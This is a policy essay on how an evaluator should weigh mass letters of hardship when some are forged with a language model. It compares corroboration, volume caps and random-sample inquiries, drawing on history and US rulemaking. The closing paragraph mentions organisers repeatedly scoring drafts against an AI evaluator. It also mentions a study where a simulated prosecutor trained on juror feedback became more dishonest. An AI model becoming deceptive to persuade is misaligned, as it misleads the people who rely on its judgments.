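Scepticism about reports of German atrocities in 1914 went too far, and between the wars many people came to doubt the real massacres as well as the myths. Tales of soldiers cutting off children's hands were false, but John Horne and Alan Kramer's *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001) establishes from German, Belgian and French records that the invaders deliberately killed about 6,500 civilians.

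An evaluator can make the same mistake with e, its estimate of how likely a campaign was to produce a batch of letters even without widespread hardship. Suppose it exposes one forged batch and raises e from 0.05 to 0.5 for every batch it receives. An honest batch, however large, can then raise its probability of widespread hardship from 0.2 to only 0.33, instead of 0.83. It would do better to raise e for the organiser who sent the forgeries and for anyone using the same methods, and leave it almost unchanged for an advice centre unconnected with them.

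Reports of the Holocaust reached readers who remembered the propaganda of the First World War. In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, advised against publicly endorsing reports that Germans were killing Poles in gas chambers. The reports reminded him of the corpse-fat story. Britain and the United States removed the reference to gas chambers from the declaration they were drafting. Walter Laqueur's *The Terrible Secret* (1980) and Deborah Lipstadt's *Beyond Belief* (1986), which examines the American press, treat the memory of that propaganda as one reason people who had the information did not believe it.

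Other evidence suggests that this memory mattered less. Cavendish-Bentinck accepted in the same note that Germany was trying to destroy all Jews who weren't fit for manual labour, so he doubted the method of killing more than the murders themselves. The Allied governments had publicly condemned the extermination of the Jews in December 1942. In a Gallup poll the following month, 47% of Americans believed that two million Jews had been killed, while 29% thought it was a rumour. David Wyman's *The Abandonment of the Jews* (1984) puts much more weight on antisemitism, hostility to immigration and a lack of political will. Britain's Ministry of Information had advised in 1941 that propaganda about German atrocities should deal with indisputably innocent people, and "not with Jews".

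These explanations can all be partly true, and no one can test how much difference the corpse-fat story made in the 1940s. But they call for different remedies. Better corroboration would have helped if officials honestly doubted the reports. It would have changed little if they believed enough of them and preferred not to act, because the old fabrications then mainly gave them a respectable excuse. A benefits agency that cites one forged letter as its reason for ignoring 399 others may be in either position. One way to tell is to check what it did about the cases it had already accepted as true.

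## Rules for weighting reports, compared on one case

An agency that ignores 399 letters because one was forged is following a rule for weighing testimony, though few people would defend it. Five other rules are easier to defend:

- Believe a report unless there is reason to doubt it.
- Give a report no weight without corroboration.
- Weigh what the reports say and ignore how many there are.
- Limit how much any one source can count for.
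- Let reports open an inquiry, but don't let them settle the verdict.

### Two versions of the 400 letters

Suppose the missed-appointment rule stopped payments to 8,000 people last year, and one in five of those who suffered serious hardship wrote to the evaluator. The evaluator received 400 letters. In the mostly genuine batch, 360 letters are true and 40 are invented, so 1,800 people suffered serious hardship, or 22.5% of the 8,000. In the mostly forged batch, 20 letters are true and one organiser wrote the other 380, so 100 people suffered serious hardship, or 1.25%.

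The two batches look alike. The organiser used a language model to vary his letters and a stolen list to sign them, so every name belongs to somebody whose payment stopped. The evaluator will condemn the rule if it estimates that at least a tenth of the 8,000 suffered serious hardship, and clear it otherwise. It also knows that one sufferer in five writes, so it multiplies the number of letters it accepts by five. (A real evaluator would have to guess that figure. And one that thought a benefits rule should never ruin anybody would condemn this rule in both cases.)

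### Believe unless there is reason to doubt

Under this weighting rule, claimants don't have to prove their honesty before anyone listens. The evaluator accepts all 400 letters, estimates that 2,000 people, or 25%, suffered, and condemns the rule being evaluated. That estimate is nearly right for the mostly genuine batch but 20 times too high for the mostly forged one.

Under this rule, a reason to doubt has to be about a particular letter or source, such as 380 letters that one account submitted. The fact that anybody with a language model can forge letters can't be enough, because it applies to every letter, and the evaluator would then never believe anyone. The rule therefore works only if the evaluator can notice signs of fraud in particular letters or sources. If it discovers the fraud late, it may stop believing the 20 genuine writers too, because it now has a reason to doubt the whole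 batch.

*Why You Ought to Defer* (2022) argues for a stronger duty, under which listeners from outside a marginalised group should defer to its members' testimony about their experience of being marginalised unless something defeats that duty. The article separates believing a speaker from acting appropriately on what she says. Applying that distinction, an evaluator could recommend restoring a claimant's payment while remaining unsure whether her story is true.

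### What affected people know best

Calls for deference often draw on standpoint theory, which *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference* (Tilton and Toole) traces back to Marx, who thought workers were better placed than owners to see how owners exploited them. The theory's two central claims are that social position shapes what people know, and that people with little power can have an advantage in understanding some things. For example, officials who run the missed-appointment rule see attendance figures, which may well have improved, while a claimant sees that her letter came after the appointment and that nobody answers the phone.

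Many standpoint theorists now add that people don't have this advantage automatically but earn it by working together to understand what is happening to them. This is awkward for an evaluator that favors independent reports, because the claimants who understand the rule best may be the ones who have talked to each other most. The evaluator can still use what they know by treating an association's explanation of why payments stop as a hypothesis to test.

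Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, criticises the habit of deferring to whichever member of a group is present, though he does not dispute the basic theory. A journalist once offered him a story because he is Black and she isn't. He was a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. The advantages that made his life different from the lives in the story also made it likely that she would be talking to him.

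People who write letters are a selected group too, because they can write and still think writing might help. The mostly forged batch is an extreme case, since an evaluator that deferred to "the claimants" would usually be deferring to the organiser.

Tilton and Toole conclude that standpoint theory calls for including marginalised people, not deferring to them. Most people could learn climate science, but they defer to climate scientists because they don't have time. Pure deference, a term borrowed from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, applies to truths that a person has no other way to reach. If only claimants could understand what was wrong with the rule, the evaluator would have no way to tell a claimant's insight from an organiser's invention. Tilton and Toole also worry that people who habitually defer never learn to ask critical questions or look for evidence.

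A claimant's authority about her own experience therefore doesn't by itself give her authority about the verdict. She knows what it was like to go without food, but has no special knowledge of how many other people did. Whether the rule is acceptable also depends on people she has never met, including any claimants who say it helped them. Deferring to claimants can't settle the verdict if they disagree about it.

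Her moral views can still be valuable. She might point out that caseworkers make people explain their absences in a crowded waiting room, which is humiliating. The evaluator may have missed this, and can now include it in its own reasoning without taking her verdict on trust.

### Give no weight without corroboration

The organiser has 380 letters but no documents, so he achieves nothing under this rule. The verdict also rests on evidence that other people can inspect, which matters when the verdict will affect thousands of them.

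Suppose 30% of genuine writers can supply a bank statement or a landlord's notice. In the mostly forged batch, the evaluator counts 6 letters, estimates that 30 people suffered and rightly clears the rule. In the mostly genuine batch, it counts 108 letters, estimates that 540 people suffered, or 6.75%, and wrongly clears the rule because it ignored 252 truthful people without documents. The people a policy harms most may have the fewest documents, as the Windrush claimants found.

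The evaluator could look for corroboration itself, by phoning landlords and demanding the agency's records. This would rescue many of the 252, but it would cost money and do little for harms that leave no record.

Giving an undocumented letter no weight is also a strong claim, because it sets the letter's likelihood ratio at exactly 1. If the true ratio were only 1.1, a hundred independent letters would have a combined ratio of about 13,800 (1.1^100), and the evaluator would ignore all of that evidence. Independent letters also corroborate one another, since corroboration is support from a source that did not depend on the report. A defender of the rule therefore has to decide whether a second independent letter counts as corroboration. If it does, the rule mostly just requires letters to be independent. Otherwise, the rule discards good evidence.

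### Weigh content and ignore volume

US agencies follow something close to this rule when they make regulations. An agency publishes a proposal, the public sends in "data, views, or arguments", and courts expect the agency to respond to comments that raise significant issues. Herz (2021) writes in *Mass Comments’ Opportunity Costs* that agencies, courts and academics agree that the process is not a referendum.

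In *Richard J. Pierce, Jr. on the Harmful Public Misperception*, Pierce makes the best case for ignoring how many comments each side sends. He argues that agencies should base rules on evidence and that comment counts don't reliably measure even public opinion, so comments that only state support or opposition have no value to the agency. If people keep believing that the counts matter, he expects both sides of the next net-neutrality dispute to send even more comments and companies in other industries to copy them. Comments that contain evidence would then be harder to find.

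The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, was more cautious. Its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) discusses all three types together but says agencies need not treat them alike. Agencies may post one example of a set of identical comments, but any total they report should include every copy. People whose names appear on comments they didn't send should be able to ask the agency to remove or anonymise them. ACUS takes no position on whether the number of comments should influence a decision. Its consultants wrote in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) that they knew of no evidence that such comments had done widespread harm to rulemaking.

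The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), H.R. 9643, would turn some of this advice into law. The bill would make agencies label mass comments and check, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment. As introduced in July 2026, it would let an agency post one sample of a mass comment if the agency also stated how many people had sent it. A member of Congress who supported an earlier version, quoted in Vote Smart's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*, said the count would allow the volume of public sentiment to register. Representative James Comer's replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), drops both the single-sample option and the duty to state the number. Both texts let agencies decide how to consider mass comments.

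The House oversight committee approved an amended version by 24 votes to 19. According to Legis1, a political news and data service, only Republicans voted for it and only Democrats voted against it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) dates the vote to 22 July and lists no later action.

The bill would probably do little about the organiser in the benefits example. He is human and could paste in 380 letters himself. The bill defines mass comments as identical or substantively identical, and his letters describe 380 different misfortunes.

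Ignoring how many comments say the same thing makes most sense when they make an argument. If one comment shows that a proposal exceeds the agency's legal powers, a thousand copies don't make it more correct. But it does matter whether 100 or 1,800 people are in serious hardship. Pierce criticizes comments that state a preference without evidence, so it doesn't follow that an evaluator should ignore how many people a rule has hurt.

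An evaluator that ignores volume lists the distinct points in the 400 letters, such as late appointment letters, a six-week wait to reapply and lost homes. The list could be the same for both batches, and the evaluator would then reach the same verdict both times, condemning the rule if the points persuade it and clearing the rule if they don't. An invented point also counts as much as a true one, so the organiser could have got the same result without 379 of his letters.

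The evaluator also loses the warning that a surge in reports can give. Suppose an agency usually gets ten letters a month about missed appointments and suddenly gets 400. Either many people are suffering or someone is running a campaign, and the agency should want to know which. The law professor Nina Mendelson makes a similar point in The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* (2021). She agrees that rulemaking can't be a vote, but thinks a large volume of comments can alert an agency to something it has overlooked or to a widespread misunderstanding. She also argues that an agency shouldn't dismiss a comment because a campaign group suggested the wording, since companies pay professionals to draft theirs.

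The number of comments seems to have had little effect on the rules agencies write. Prasad, in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*, describes a study of about 1,000 campaigns aimed at 21 rules that the EPA proposed between 2012 and 2016. The campaigns did not lead to substantive changes in the final rules. We would expect this result if the EPA ignored volume, but also if it had already considered the campaigns' arguments.

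### Limit what any one source can prove

An evaluator can learn something from the number of letters while limiting what an organiser gains by adding more. For example, it could group letters by who collected or submitted them and count at most ten from each group toward its estimate.

If the mostly genuine batch came from 40 unconnected advice centres, ten letters from each, all 400 count and the evaluator rightly condemns the rule. In the mostly forged batch, the organiser's 380 letters count as ten. The 20 genuine claimants wrote separately, so their letters count in full. Their letters are only a twentieth of the batch but two thirds of the 30 that count. The evaluator estimates that 30 × 5 = 150 people suffered, or 1.9%, and rightly clears the rule.

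Some existing proposals have a similar effect. Mendelson (2013), in *Should Mass Comments Count?*, suggests limiting how many identical comments one person can file and requiring groups that sponsor comment websites to identify themselves. ACUS suggests that agencies may invite organisers to submit one comment with many signatures instead of many copies.

The cap gives badly wrong results if the evaluator groups the letters incorrectly, or if genuine victims have organised. An organiser who used 38 front groups could get all 380 of his letters counted. If one claimants' association had collected the whole mostly genuine batch, the batch would count as ten letters. Because the victims had cooperated, the evaluator would estimate that 50 people, or 0.6%, had suffered, and would clear the rule.

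To avoid this, the evaluator can treat the cap as a starting point. If it checked 20 of the association's letters at random and confirmed 18, it could reasonably count about 360 of the 400. If the same check found no real people behind the organiser's letters, it could stop counting them. The cap also shouldn't affect how much the evaluator believes each writer about her own case.

### Let a report open an inquiry

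Táíwò describes a case in which residents' reports led to decisive evidence. In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River, and a month later residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled alarming. These reports couldn't prove that the water contained lead, but they were an excellent reason to test it. The state's environment department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. It later produced a report on lead levels that left out two contaminated samples. Residents recruited outside scientists and gave their neighbours sampling kits, and the results helped turn the poisoning into a national scandal.

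An inquiry can also show that a fear is mostly unfounded. Mendelson describes how people worried about airbags wrote to the US Department of Transportation in the 1990s, asking to be allowed to switch them off. The department held focus groups, concluded that many of the worries rested on misconceptions, and chose a public information campaign over letting everyone disable their airbags. Mendelson had already suggested in *Foreword* (2011) that numerous comments might at least prompt an agency to investigate further.

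In the benefits example, the evaluator picks 200 of the 8,000 names at random and asks those people what happened to them, using hard garbling if they are afraid to answer. If everyone answers accurately, it should find about 45 cases of serious hardship in the mostly genuine version and two or three in the mostly forged one. It reaches the right verdict in both versions, and the organiser can't choose who is in the sample.

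But if an inquiry takes three months and the agency keeps stopping payments at the same rate, another 2,000 people will lose theirs, and in the mostly genuine version about 450 of them will fall into serious hardship. The accused agency might run the inquiry itself, or use it as an excuse to do nothing. An organiser could also keep an agency busy for years by sending new letters each time an inquiry ended. The evaluator can reduce these risks by setting a deadline, appointing outside investigators and reopening a settled question only when it has new evidence. It can't remove the delay, so it has to decide what should happen to the rule during the inquiry.

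The evaluator could also overlook the 20 genuine writers. A random sample of 200 from 8,000 will probably include none of them (the expected number is 0.5). The evaluator can estimate prevalence without them, and so has to follow up their cases separately.

### What each rule does with the letters

| Rule | Mostly genuine batch (true figure 22.5%) | Mostly forged batch (true figure 1.25%) | The 20 genuine writers in the forged batch |
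|---|---|---|---|
| Believe unless there is reason to doubt | Estimates 25% and rightly condemns | Estimates 25% and wrongly condemns | Believed at first, perhaps doubted once the fraud comes out |
| No weight without corroboration | Estimates 6.75% and wrongly clears | Estimates 0.4% and rightly clears | 6 count and 14 don't |
| Weigh content, ignore volume | Makes no estimate | Makes no estimate and reaches the same verdict | Their points count as much as the organiser's inventions |
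| At most ten letters per source | Estimates 25% and rightly condemns | Estimates 1.9% and rightly clears | All 20 count in full |
| Open an inquiry | Estimates about 22.5% and rightly condemns, months later | Estimates about 1% and rightly clears, months later | Wait, and probably miss the sample |

The cap does so well partly because the example groups the letters correctly. The inquiry doesn't depend on that grouping, but it needs a reasonably complete list of affected people, honest answers and a few months. An evaluator could use the cap to decide how urgently to act, and the inquiry to reach a verdict.

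### How sure the evaluator has to be

While the inquiry runs, the agency can keep the rule or suspend it. Suppose three more months of a harmful rule would do £4 million of damage, after subtracting whatever good the rule does. Suspending a fair rule for three months would cost £2 million, mostly in missed appointments. Let p be the probability that the rule is harmful. Keeping the rule has an expected cost of p × £4 million, and suspending it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × £2 million. Suspending is cheaper when

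p > 2 / (2 + 4) = 1/3

Now suppose the agency can't suspend the rule. It can only abolish it, and restoring it would take five years. Wrongly abolishing a fair rule would then cost £40 million, so abolishing it at once is better than waiting three months for the inquiry only when

p > 40 / (40 + 4) ≈ 0.91

If the evaluator thinks the rule is as likely to be harmful as not, waiting has an expected cost of £2 million, suspending £1 million and abolishing £20 million. Suspending is best because the agency can undo the mistake if the inquiry clears the rule. (This assumes that the inquiry gets the right answer.)

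Letters alone could justify suspending the rule but not abolishing it. With a prior of 0.2 and a 5% chance that a campaign would have produced the letters anyway, the 1/e ceiling keeps p at or below 0.83, however many letters arrive. That is above the 1/3 threshold for suspension but below the 0.91 threshold for abolition. If a campaign had at least an even chance of producing the letters, they couldn't raise p above 1/3.

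Some harms to claimants are also irreversible, and these lower the threshold. If people were permanently losing their homes, and three months of a harmful rule did £18 million of damage, the threshold for suspending it would be 2 / (2 + 18) = 0.1. The prior of 0.2 is already higher than that, so the agency should suspend the rule even before reading any letters. Someone who doesn't think a person's home can be traded against missed appointments will object to this arithmetic, but more letters won't settle that disagreement because it is about the moral premise.

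A single claimant's payment needs a different threshold. Suppose a month's payment is £400, and wrongly refusing it does £4,000 of harm. Paying everyone in the mostly forged batch would waste 380 × £400 = £152,000, while refusing everyone would do 20 × £4,000 = £80,000 of harm. Phoning all 400 people named on the letters, at £20 a call, would cost £8,000. If the calls showed which letters were real, the 20 genuine claimants could be paid even though 95% of the batch was forged.

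### Should the evaluator publish its rule?

ACUS advises agencies to tell the public how they handle mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments, and to explain which kinds of comments help most. H.R. 9643 would require agencies to set a policy on mass and computer-generated comments and, where practicable, post it online. Many people seem to misunderstand the process. The Federalist Society's *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, which describes a panel discussion, says the public tends to see commenting as a vote, while regulators value comments only for technical information. People who think they are voting will focus on sending more letters rather than more informative ones.

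Manipulators read published rules too, as the forgers at the Claims Conference did. But keeping a rule secret may do more to confuse claimants than to stop organisers. An organiser who takes part in many consultations can try different letters and see which work, while a claimant may write only once.

Suppose the evaluator announces that only documented letters will count, and this raises the share of genuine writers who enclose a document from 30% to 60%. In the mostly genuine batch, 216 letters now count. The estimate rises to 1,080 people, or 13.5%, and the evaluator rightly condemns the rule. In the mostly forged batch, 12 genuine letters count. The organiser needs 160 documented letters to reach the 10% threshold, so he has to forge 148 documents. He knows from the announcement what to forge, but forging it is hard work, whereas a claimant who has a bank statement only has to enclose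 it.

Publishing a rule does more harm when an organiser can meet its requirement with almost no effort. If the evaluator announces that it will count at most ten letters from each group, an organiser can invent more groups. The evaluator could instead say that it limits the influence of each source, without giving the number. It can publish its full plan for a random sample, because an organiser who knows that the evaluator will draw 200 names from the agency's list still can't choose which names are drawn.

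An institution that uses an AI evaluator also has to decide whether people can test letters on it. An organiser with access could submit a draft, see how much the estimate moved, rewrite the letter and repeat this thousands of times. Wei and colleagues trained a simulated prosecutor on similar feedback from a juror, and it became more persuasive and more dishonest. The institution could publish its full rule but not let anyone score drafts against the system. Claimants would lose little, because they could learn what to put in their letters from the written rule.
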